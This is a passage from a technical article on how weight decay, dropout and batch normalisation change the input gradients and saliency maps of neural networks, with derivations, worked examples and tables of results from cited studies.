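For these experiments they used plain stochastic gradient descent, without data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, so that nothing else would mask the effect. The CIFAR-10 result held when they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With Adam the results were less clear overall, though the L2 penalty still kept geometric complexity down for most of training.

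Geometric complexity measures only the size of the gradients, though, so these results do not show that the saliency maps became any clearer.

### A limit on curvature

Small weights also limit how fast the gradient can change. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this for a fully connected network with $L$ layers and one output, whose activation function $\sigma$ is twice differentiable. If $|\sigma'|$ is never more than $\Sigma_1$ and $|\sigma''|$ never more than $\Sigma_2$, then the Hessian $H$ with respect to the input satisfies

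$$\|H\|_F \le \sum_{m=1}^{L} \Sigma_2\, \Sigma_1^{L+m-2}\, (n_1 n_2 \cdots n_m)(n_1 n_2 \cdots n_L)$$

where $n_l$ is the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix of layer $l$.

The sum has one term per layer because of the product rule. The gradient is a product of the weights and the slopes of the activation functions, and the slopes in every layer can change when the input changes. The $m$th term covers the change in layer $m$. The slopes there change at a rate that depends on the weights in layers 1 to $m$, because those weights determine how strongly the input affects that layer's values. The same weights already appear once in the gradient, so their norms occur twice in the $m$th term.

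With one layer, the formula reduces to $\|w\|^2\, \Sigma_2$. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses this case, in which $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$ and the input gradient is $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,w$. The weight norm and the curvature of the activation function control how much the gradient can change. But the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the saliency map looks the same at every input when drawn on a relative colour scale, apart from a possible change of sign. A limit on the change in the gradient can therefore be a poor measure of how much the displayed map changes.

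For three layers with softplus units, $\Sigma_1 = 1$ and $\Sigma_2 = \beta/4$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus bends. The table shows, for $\beta = 10$, how the limits change when all three weight norms fall by 10 per cent, from 2 to 1.8.

| Limit | Norms of 2 | Norms of 1.8 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 8 | 5.8 | 0.73 |
| Curvature, first term | 40 | 26.2 | 0.66 |
| Curvature, second term | 80 | 47.2 | 0.59 |
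| Curvature, third term | 160 | 85.0 | 0.53 |
| Curvature, total | 280 | 158.5 | 0.57 |

Weight decay lowers the limit on curvature faster than the limit on slope, so it might make the gradient more stable even relative to its own size.

Dombrowski and colleagues' version for ReLU networks instead counts the kinks on the path between two inputs. Crossing one kink can change the gradient by at most the product of all the weight norms. The same product also limits the slope, so shrinking the weights lowers both limits by the same factor. The gradient could still change as much relative to its size as before, unless the path also crosses fewer kinks.

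### Does decay only rescale the network?

A serious objection to the whole argument is that a network can become flatter by every measure that depends on scale without its saliency maps becoming any cleaner. Suppose a three-layer ReLU network has no biases, and we multiply every weight by 0.9. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9z) = 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, each layer passes the factor on, and the output and its gradient are both multiplied by $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ at every input. Every kink stays where it was, the predicted classes don't change, and neither does a saliency map that shows values relative to the largest one.

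Weight decay is likely to have some effect of this kind. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can usually reduce its loss further by scaling up the logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the standard classification loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability) is 0.127, and doubling the logits reduces it to 0.018. Without regularisation, the loss therefore favours larger weights long after the predictions have settled, and weight decay limits their growth.

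The objection is weaker for other networks. If the network has biases and only the weights shrink, the kinks move: a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ switches on at $x = 0.5$, but halving its weight moves the switch to $x = 1$. In a softplus network, shrinking the weights also makes the bends gentler. If $s_\beta$ is the softplus with sharpness $\beta$, then

$$s_{10}(0.9z) = 0.9\, s_{9}(z)$$

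so a 10 per cent cut in the weights of the first layer has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 9 and scaling the layer's output by 0.9. The effect builds up from layer to layer, and the second and third layers behave as if $\beta$ were 8.1 and 7.3. This is why the three curvature terms in the table fall faster than the slope.

Weight decay doesn't shrink all the weights equally during training, because the loss gradient opposes the decay of weights whose shrinkage would increase the loss. The result differs from simple rescaling by an amount that depends on the trained network, and a measure that ignores scale can detect the difference.

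### Map stability at different strengths of decay

Dombrowski and colleagues used such a measure on CIFAR-10. They trained one ReLU network at each of five decay strengths, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Each network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with biases but no batch normalisation or dropout. They used the noise test described earlier, which compares each test image's saliency maps before and after adding noise to the image. They summed the absolute values over the three colour channels and scaled each map to sum to one.

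They compared the two maps, $u$ and $v$, mainly by the Pearson correlation:

$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the average values of the maps. Multiplying a map by 0.73 multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by 0.73 and leaves the correlation unchanged. If decay did nothing but rescale the network, every row of the table below would show the same correlations.

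| Decay strength $\lambda$ | Test accuracy (%) | Correlation, 0.5% noise | Correlation, 1% noise | Correlation, 2.5% noise | Average weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 30.8 |
| 0.00005 | 86.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 23.3 |
| 0.0005 | 88.6 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 11.4 |
| 0.005 | 86.1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 81.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 3.6 |

(The noise levels are standard deviations, as a percentage of the range of pixel values.)

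The correlations rise a good deal, so rescaling cannot be the whole explanation. The clearest comparison is between no decay and a decay strength of 0.005. The two networks are almost equally accurate, but the correlation at the highest noise level is nearly twice as high with decay.

The most stable maps needed stronger weight decay than the best accuracy did. Raising weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.005 lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and increased the correlation from 0.45 to 0.62. Raising it further to 0.01 lowered accuracy by another 4.7 points and barely improved stability. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone would therefore give only part of the available improvement in stability.

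Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern for four other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and for two other kinds of noise. But these results come from one small architecture and one dataset, with a single network at each weight decay strength. They also cover only stability, and a stable map can still be grainy or misleading.

### How much of the fall in curvature is rescaling?

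The same experiments suggest that rescaling accounts for much of the fall in measured curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained softplus networks, whose Hessian norm they could estimate directly. With $\beta = 10$, raising the decay strength from 0 to 0.005 lowered the average weight norm from 30.0 to 4.8 and the Hessian norm from 504 to 9.5. It also raised the correlation at the highest noise level from 0.34 to 0.64.

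A network trained with no decay but a small penalty on the Hessian norm had maps nearly as stable as those of the network with strong decay, with a correlation of 0.60, even though its Hessian norm was 57, about six times as large. If the Hessian norm alone determined stability, its maps should have been much less stable. The most likely explanation is that strong decay had also shrunk the gradients, so the same relative change in a map corresponded to a much smaller Hessian. Normalised curvature was meant to solve this problem.

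The main result in Dombrowski and colleagues' paper is that combining weight decay, softplus units and a Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. Decay alone, at the strength used in the combination (0.0005), raised it only to 0.45. Replacing the ReLU with the softplus as well brought it to 0.49, and adding the Hessian penalty brought it to 0.73. Softplus units and the same Hessian penalty also gave a correlation of 0.73 without any decay.

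Adding decay to the other two treatments raised the network's accuracy from 85.7 to 88.2 per cent. None of the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained without decay exceeded 86.5 per cent. In the combination, decay seems to have mainly raised accuracy, while the Hessian penalty had most of the effect on the maps.

### How decay can change the pattern of a gradient

A small example shows why decay can change the relative sizes of the entries in a gradient, and not just their overall scale. Suppose a linear model has two unrelated features with equal variance, and the gradient that best fits the data is (2, 0.05). The second entry may be a chance pattern in the training set. If $p$ is one entry of the learned gradient and $t$ is the best-fitting value, training with an L2 penalty minimises

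$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p - t)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}p^2$$

and the solution is $p = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the gradient becomes (1.82, 0.045), which is only a rescaled version of the original.

Now give the model a second layer, so that each feature passes through two weights $a$ and $b$ in turn, and $p = ab$. The penalty is now $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$. For a given product, this is smallest when $a$ and $b$ have the same size, and its value is then $\lambda|p|$. Training therefore minimises

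$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p - t)^2 + \lambda|p|$$

A penalty on $|p|$ pulls equally hard on small and large entries. For positive $t$, the solution is $t - \lambda$ if $t$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. The gradient becomes (1.9, 0), so the strong feature's entry shrinks by 5 per cent and the weak feature disappears from the map.

This example has no ReLU units, and its features never share a weight. In ordinary networks, something similar may happen to whole directions in the space of inputs or hidden values. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices during training, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions. Stronger decay pushed more of these values towards zero, which lowered the matrices' rank, the number of independent directions they respond to.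 Moderate decay could improve performance. Very strong decay left matrices of much lower rank in networks that still generalised, and too much decay made the weights collapse.

Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its rank, so this is further evidence that decay does more than rescale. It may also affect saliency maps. The last factor in a network's Jacobian is the first weight matrix, $W_1$, so every input gradient is a combination of the rows of $W_1$. If $W_1$ has rank 20, the gradients for all images lie in the same 20-dimensional space, which leaves less room for arbitrary components that the data do not rule out. The study did not examine input gradients, so it doesn't show whether the remaining directions are the ones that matter.

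Too strong a weight penalty can remove too many features. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) compared regularisers in networks that classify time series, and found that an L2 penalty no longer reliably improved accuracy at a strength of about 0.03. When a penalty on the absolute values of the weights was too strong, a network failed to learn even a two-class task. The study suggests that such penalties leave the network with fewer learned features, which can affect the faithfulness scores of its saliency maps in addition to any effect of lower accuracy.

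We should not expect weight decay alone to produce the sparse saliency maps that adversarial training is known for. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and a second penalty on the size of the input gradient. In this theory, training selects the classifiers that best balance two quantities. The first is the Barron norm, which roughly measures how much total weight a two-layer network needs to represent the function. The second, which favours gradients with few non-zero entries, is the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

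### Frequency of the learned function

Weight decay also affects how quickly a network's predictions change from one image to another. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured this on CIFAR-10 for six convolutional networks. A function has high frequencies if its output rises and falls over short distances in input space, like the small sine wave in the earlier example. Nobody can compute the full frequency content of a function of 3,072 pixel values, so the paper used two indirect tests.

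In the first test, they softened each training label by an amount that varied as a sine wave with the norm of the image, and recorded when the network began to fit this wave during training. A network that resists high frequencies should take longer to do so. In the second, they moved in small steps along a straight line between two test images and recorded how far the predicted probabilities had moved from their starting values. They used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from every combination of two classes, excluding any pair with a misclassified image.

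Both tests gave the same result. With stronger decay, the networks fitted the wave later, and their predictions changed more smoothly between images, whether or not the images were from the same class. The trend appeared in all six networks. In the network described in most detail, accuracy was highest at decay strengths of 0.0005 and 0.001, and lower with weaker or stronger decay. The best strength in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment was also 0.0005, although the two architectures are quite different.

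The rescaling objection applies to the second test because that test uses probabilities. Suppose the difference between two logits falls steadily from 10 to −10 along the line between two images. The probability of the first class then drops from 0.9 to 0.1 over the middle 22 per cent of the line. If we halve the logits, the same drop takes up 44 per cent of the line, so the function looks smoother although only its scale has changed. The label test is less vulnerable to this objection, but it measures how fast a network learns a pattern, not the shape of the trained function. Lines between photographs also pass through blends of two images that are unlike anything in the dataset, and the network's behaviour on those blends may matter little for the maps that people look at.

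Fridovich-Keil and colleagues distinguish the frequency of the function, which describes how the output changes as the whole input moves, from the frequency of an image, which describes how values differ between neighbouring pixels. Their results therefore support the claim that weight decay makes functions vary more slowly, but do not show that it makes a single saliency map less grainy.

### Curvature in the weights

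Researchers who study weight decay also use "curvature" for the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, often called sharpness. This differs from the curvature that limits changes in a saliency map, which is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. For the model $f(x) = wx$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $x^2$, which is 100 at $x = 10$, but the second derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$ is zero everywhere.

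Sharpness tends to rise during training until the optimiser's steps are on the verge of becoming unstable. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) found that weight decay slows this rise and lowers the level at which sharpness settles. This is useful for choosing a learning rate, but it does not directly show how stable the input gradients are.

There is a closer connection between the two kinds of slope. If an input reaches the rest of the network $g$ only through the product $wx$, the derivative of $g(wx)$ is $w\,g'(wx)$ with respect to the input and $x\,g'(wx)$ with respect to the weight. Therefore

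$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{w}{x}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

For a given sensitivity of the output to a weight, a smaller weight means a smaller input gradient. Dherin and colleagues prove a similar inequality for deep networks, which bounds the input gradient by the gradient with respect to the weights, times a factor that depends on the size of each layer's weights and inputs. Like geometric complexity, this inequality concerns the size of the input gradient, and it doesn't limit how fast the gradient changes direction.

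## How does dropout change the function and its gradients?

Weight decay shrinks every weight at the same rate, regardless of the data. Dropout has, on average, the same effect as a penalty that depends on the data, although it includes no explicit term for the size of the weights. We can calculate this penalty exactly for linear regression with dropout on the input features.

### The penalty in linear regression

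Let $q$ be the probability of dropping a feature, so that $q = 1 - p$ in the earlier notation. A common version of dropout scales up the surviving features during training, instead of scaling down the weights afterwards. Each feature $x_j$ becomes 0 with probability $q$ and $x_j/(1-q)$ otherwise. The noisy feature $\tilde x_j$ still has mean $x_j$, and its variance is

$$(1-q)\,\frac{x_j^2}{(1-q)^2} - x_j^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}\,x_j^2$$

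The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. Dropout treats each feature independently, so the variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot\tilde x)^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

Averaged over the training set, the last term is $q/(1-q)$ times the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by its feature's mean square. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive this as a special case of a more general penalty.

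Now suppose two features are identical, with a mean square of 1, and the target is equal to either of them. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With $q = 0.5$ the factor $q/(1-q)$ is 1, so putting all the weight on one feature costs $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$, and splitting it costs $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Dropout therefore spreads the weight, and with it the attribution, over redundant features. (It also shrinks the weights. The lowest total of error and penalty is at ⅓ each.)

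An ordinary L2 penalty would also split the weight here, but the split would depend on the features' units. If the first feature gives a length in centimetres and the second gives the same length in millimetres, then $x_2 = 10x_1$. Among the weights that fit the data perfectly, the L2 penalty favours about 0.01 and 0.1, so the second feature supplies 99 per cent of the prediction. Dropout favours 0.5 and 0.05, so each feature supplies half. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) lists dropout's insensitivity to the scale of the features among its differences from weight decay. With dropout, the raw gradient is still ten times larger for the first feature, so only a map that multiplies the gradient by the input would show the even split.

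### When spreading helps and when it blurs

If two features are interchangeable, the most informative map splits the credit evenly between them. Without a penalty, the random initial weights could determine which of two duplicate blood tests gets the credit, and a reader might conclude that the other is irrelevant.

Spreading weight across features is less useful when one feature carries the signal and the other is only correlated with it. Suppose the target is exactly $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression gives the gradient (1, 0). With dropout at $q = 0.5$, the best weights are about (0.37, 0.28), so $x_2$ gets three quarters as much attribution as $x_1$ even though it adds no information. The gradient still describes the model accurately, since the model uses both features, but it is a worse guide to which feature determines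 the target.

Large groups of redundant features can also look faint. If 100 identical pixels share a total weight of 1 equally, each gets 0.01, and an unrelated pixel with a weight of 0.05 looks five times as important as each of them.

Some evidence from trained networks suggests that dropout spreads saliency more evenly. *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) compared four networks trained with dropout and four trained without it, adding up the saliency of each type of brain scan. With dropout, the networks learned at roughly equal rates from all types except FLAIR. *Reflash Dropout in Image Super-Resolution* (2021) found that dropout also evened out saliency across a network's internal feature channels.

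### Confident predictions weaken the penalty

For a classifier with two classes and a linear logit, Wager and colleagues approximate the dropout penalty by

$$R \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$$

where $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. The factor $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A weight also costs nothing on examples where its feature is zero. A rare feature can therefore keep a large weight if it leads to confident predictions whenever it appears.

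Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each present in 4 per cent of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. On test examples containing some of the useful features, accuracy was 73 per cent with dropout and 66 per cent with an L2 penalty. Dropout should therefore be less likely than weight decay to remove a rare but decisive word from a saliency map.

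However, dropout may not stop the logits from growing. Take a single feature that is always 1, with a positive label and $q = 0.5$. Dropout removes the feature half the time, and the loss is then 0.69 whatever the weight $w$. The rest of the time the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-2w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows. Training would therefore increase $w$, and the slope of the logit, without limit. At $w = 5$, the approximate formula gives a penalty of 0.08, but the exact value is 0.34. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* warns that such approximations can mislead even for one-layer networks, and shows that with more layers and a squared-error loss, the penalty can be negative and can fall as the dropout rate rises.

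### The explicit penalty in deep networks

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) extends the calculation to hidden layers. It separates dropout's explicit effect, which is to change the average loss that training minimises, from its implicit effect, which is to add randomness to each update.

For the explicit effect, dropping units changes a layer's values by random amounts with mean zero, so the first-order change in the loss averages out. The main second-order term is

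$$R(x) \approx \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_k h_k^2\; j_k^\top H_{\text{out}}\, j_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the value of unit $k$, $j_k$ is the vector of derivatives of the logits with respect to that unit, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. If several layers have dropout, their terms add up. For a network with one output $f$ and a squared-error loss, this becomes

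$$R(x) \approx \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_k \left(h_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\right)^2$$

Each term in the penalty is the square of a unit's value times the derivative of $f$ with respect to that unit. Dropout therefore penalises large contributions from single units. This differs from penalising a steep function of the input, because the input gradient is, by the chain rule, the sum over units of $\partial f/\partial h_k$ times $\nabla_x h_k$, and the penalty does not directly limit $\nabla_x h_k$.

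If one hidden unit supplied the $x$ in the earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ and another supplied the whole wave, the wave would add at most 0.0001 to the penalty at $q = 0.5$, so dropout would barely discourage it. But a single ReLU unit can't produce a wave. A network with one hidden ReLU layer would need about 160 units to approximate it between 0 and 1, each reversing the slope as it switches on. At $x = 1$, individual units would contribute as much as 6 in either direction. These contributions would nearly cancel, but their squares would total about 2,000. Dropout therefore strongly discourages fine detail built from large contributions that cancel, but hardly discourages fine detail that needs no cancellation.

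The penalty is also unaffected by noise that shifts every logit by the same amount. If a unit contributes equally to all the logits, dropping it does not change the probabilities, so its term $j_k^\top H_{\text{out}}\, j_k$ is exactly zero. Unlike weight decay, dropout therefore does not discourage such units.

The full second-order term also includes the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden layer. Wei and colleagues omit this part because it can be negative and earlier work suggested that it matters less. Their penalty therefore limits slopes at the hidden layers but does not act directly on the curvature of the logits. Curvature with respect to the input may still fall, because the slopes of later layers multiply the curvature of earlier ones.

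A smaller slope can make the gradient map less clear. *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) trained networks on MNIST with tanh units, which flatten out for large positive and negative values. With dropout, more of the units' values lay in the flat regions, so saturation could hide more of the important features.

With one hidden layer, dropout may also reduce the number of directions the function responds to. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) summarises earlier work in which averaging over the dropout noise gives a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours low-rank matrices, as strong weight decay does.

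### The effect of the noise

To isolate the implicit effect, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over $k$ random sets of dropped units before each update. This leaves the explicit penalty unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by $k$. They trained recurrent language models on two small text datasets and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. Perplexity on held-out text got worse as $k$ increased, and adding the missing noise back restored it.

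On the Penn Treebank, one of the two collections, the best perplexity was 112.0 with a tuned L2 penalty and 73.8 with dropout. Replacing dropout with the explicit penalty alone gave 84.5, and adding artificial noise of the right form improved this to 73.0. The weighting by $H_{\text{out}}$ was essential. Penalising the slopes of all the logits equally gave 108.8, little better than the L2 penalty. A general reduction in slope, of the kind geometric complexity measures, would therefore explain little of dropout's benefit for prediction in these models.

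The noise mattered less with more data. A transformer trained on the much larger WikiText-103 had a perplexity of 23.4 with ordinary dropout, 23.1 with averaging over four sets of dropped units, 24.1 with the explicit penalty alone, and 29.5 with no regularisation.

The noise's effect on the input gradient is uncertain. The size of the noise depends on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden layers. If training drifts towards functions with less noise, as some theories suggest, those derivatives should shrink. Wei and colleagues leave a precise account to future work, and their experiments did not measure input gradients.

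### Dropout as a limit on interactions

An interaction is a joint effect of several features that cannot be split into a sum of effects of fewer features. Dropping any one of those features disrupts the interaction, so dropout rarely leaves interactions between many features intact.

Suppose the target is the product of $k$ unrelated features, each with a mean square of 1, and the model multiplies this product by a weight $w$. With dropout on the features, the expected squared error is

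$$1 - 2w + \frac{w^2}{(1-q)^k}$$

which is lowest at $w = (1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.5$, the best weight is 0.5 for a single feature, 0.25 for a pair and 0.0625 for four features. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove that dropping inputs shrinks the average effect of any $k$-way interaction by the same factor, with a remainder if the interaction is not a simple product. For dropout in a hidden layer, $k$ counts hidden units instead of input features.

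Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict pure noise from 25 random features, so every effect the networks learned was spurious. They measured interactions between features by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to the networks' outputs. Dropout on the inputs or the hidden units reduced the learned effects, and reduced high-order interactions the most. Weight decay had a similar effect only at strengths that made training unstable, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned constant functions.

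Dropout also suppresses real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues added $k$ features and an extra class to a set of newsgroup posts, and made that class the correct label only when all $k$ features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for $k = 1$ to 0.125 for $k = 3$. The best rate was zero for predicting demand for shared bicycles, where hourly, daily and weekly patterns interact.

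Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, used a different measure, based on the Shapley value. This is a feature's average contribution to the output over all the possible sets of other features that could be present. The interaction between two features is how much the presence of one changes the Shapley value of the other. Their proof that dropout weakens interactions assumes that most components of an interaction have the same sign, so the experiments matter more. They trained two convolutional networks on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images:

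| Dropout rate | AlexNet interaction (× 10⁻⁷) | AlexNet accuracy (%) | VGG-11 interaction (× 10⁻⁷) | VGG-11 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.73 | 66.2 | 9.26 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.90 | 67.1 | 9.21 | 61.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.77 | 66.6 | 9.15 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5 | 8.01 | 60.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.24 | 66.1 | 6.17 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0 | 2.69 | 28.5 |

A dropout rate of 0.7 cut interactions in AlexNet by 76 per cent with almost no change in accuracy, while the usual rate of 0.5 cut them by only 14 per cent in VGG-11. Zhang and colleagues divided the interactions by the range of the network's output, so smaller logits alone could not explain the reduction. A rate of 0.5 reduced interactions by about a third in BERT, a language model.

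### Why weaker interactions would help a gradient map

Interactions change the gradient from place to place. Consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

The function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ has derivative $1 + 2x_2$ with respect to $x_1$, which triples when $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1. Dropout at $q = 0.5$ multiplies the single-feature terms by a half and the interaction by a quarter, which gives $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$. The derivative then doubles over the same range. With no interactions, the function would be a sum of functions of single features, and each entry of the gradient would depend only on its own feature. For an image, the gradient at a pixel would then stay the same if only other pixels changed.

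Interactions are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the Hessian has about 9.4 million off-diagonal entries and only 3,072 diagonal ones, so weaker interactions could make the gradient much more stable. But the wave $0.01\sin(500x)$ has no interactions, because it involves only one feature, and its slope still changes rapidly.

The experiments also don't establish how interactions relate to input gradients. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured interactions between hidden units, and one hidden unit may already combine hundreds of pixels. Both groups measured the effect of large changes, such as removing a feature, which may be a poor guide to derivatives at a point.

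### Direct measurements of the input gradient

Few studies have measured input gradients with and without ordinary dropout, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026. The clearest figures come from *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* by Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), who trained a small convolutional network on MNIST five times with each regulariser and measured the Jacobian norm of the logits.

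| Regulariser | Test accuracy (%) | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 98.6 | 21.5 |
| L2 penalty, 0.0005 | 99.2 | 4.6 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian norm | 99.0 | 1.1 |

Dropout lowered the norm by 35 per cent, while the L2 penalty lowered it by 86 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that dropout does little to stop the logits from growing. However, the comparison covers only one strength of each regulariser, and some of the L2 penalty's advantage may come from rescaling alone. *DREG* (2026), which proposes a penalty on the Jacobian of each layer, claims that dropout has no mechanism to detect or correct harmful growth in the Jacobian. That claim is too strong, given dropout's explicit penalty on hidden-layer derivatives and the fall on MNIST, but the mechanism looks weak.

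Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found an effect in the same direction in a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with dropout before each residual block and before the final layer. The largest Jacobian norm over the training images fell as the dropout rate rose. They plot this trend but do not give the values.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, added random noise to the input, averaged the resulting changes over all the logits, and measured the variance of that average. Dropout lowered both this measure of sensitivity and the test loss. For small noise, however, the measure captures only the slope of the average logit, which has no effect on the predicted probabilities.

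There is even less evidence on how dropout affects the appearance of saliency maps. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reports maps that follow the overall structure of objects more closely, but the comparison is by eye and the method is a variant of dropout designed to make networks rely on shape. None of these studies tested whether ordinary dropout makes a saliency map more stable when the input changes slightly, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for weight decay.

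## Does batch normalisation make the function smoother or rougher?

Researchers often describe batch normalisation as a smoothing method, and *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) showed that it smooths the loss as a function of the weights. But a saliency map depends on how the output changes with the input, and the output can change steeply with the input even when the loss is smooth in the weights.

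### Smooth in the weights, steep in the input

Santurkar and colleagues trained VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. At various points in training, they moved the weights different distances in the direction of the next update and measured the loss and its gradient. With batch normalisation, the loss varied much less along this direction. Early in training, the gradient also changed less, by a factor of nearly 100. The optimiser can therefore safely take larger steps, which speeds up training.

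A unit with a single input shows why this tells us little about saliency maps. Suppose the unit's raw value is $wx$, where $w$ is positive and $x$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over the data. The raw value then has mean $wm$ and standard deviation $ws$, so batch normalisation gives

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{wx - wm}{ws} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{x - m}{s} + \beta$$

The weight cancels out, so the loss does not change with $w$, but the slope with respect to the input is $\gamma/s$. When $\gamma = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, this slope is 10.

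### The gradient through a normalised unit

In a finished network, each unit's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are fixed. If a unit has weights $w$ and its layer receives the input $x$, then (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$)

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \nabla_x y = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w$$

Without normalisation the gradient would be $w$, so batch normalisation multiplies it by $\gamma/\sigma$. With $\gamma = 1$, this makes the gradient 10 times larger if the unit's raw values have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, and 10 times smaller if $\sigma$ is 10. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the normalised unit's gradient, because $\sigma$ is multiplied by the same constant.

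The spread of a unit's raw value depends on the direction of its weight vector $w$. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. A unit with weights (1, 1) computes their sum, which has a standard deviation of 1.99, while a unit with weights (1, −1) computes their difference, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. After normalisation with $\gamma = 1$, the units' gradients are about (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −5). Batch normalisation therefore amplifies directions in which the data hardly vary, where the data provide the least information about what the gradient should be.

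This can change the pattern of a saliency map as well as its scale. If the network's output is the sum of these two units, its gradient is (2, 0) without normalisation and (5.5, −4.5) with it, so the second feature goes from having no effect to having almost as large an effect as the first.

Training can avoid this outcome by learning a small $\gamma$ for the second unit or a small weight after it. Since $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can undo the normalisation, the slopes depend on which function training finds. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* gives one reason to expect smaller slopes. It analyses a basic block with one normalised layer and finds that batch normalisation acts partly as an explicit penalty on $\gamma$.

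The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ also appears in Santurkar and colleagues' theory. They compare two networks with the same weights, one of which has an added normalisation layer, and look at how the loss depends on one unit's raw values over a batch of $m$ examples. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss in the ordinary network, $\hat g$ the corresponding gradient in the normalised one, and $\hat y$ the vector of normalised values, then

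$$\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle g, \hat y\rangle^2\right)$$

The two negative terms always make the function smoother, because the batch mean cancels any shift common to the whole batch and the batch standard deviation cancels any common stretching. After training, the mean and standard deviation no longer depend on the input, so both terms disappear and only $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ remains. Santurkar and colleagues report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice, in which case this factor would also flatten the function. But the factor could instead make the function steeper.

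### Weight decay on normalised layers

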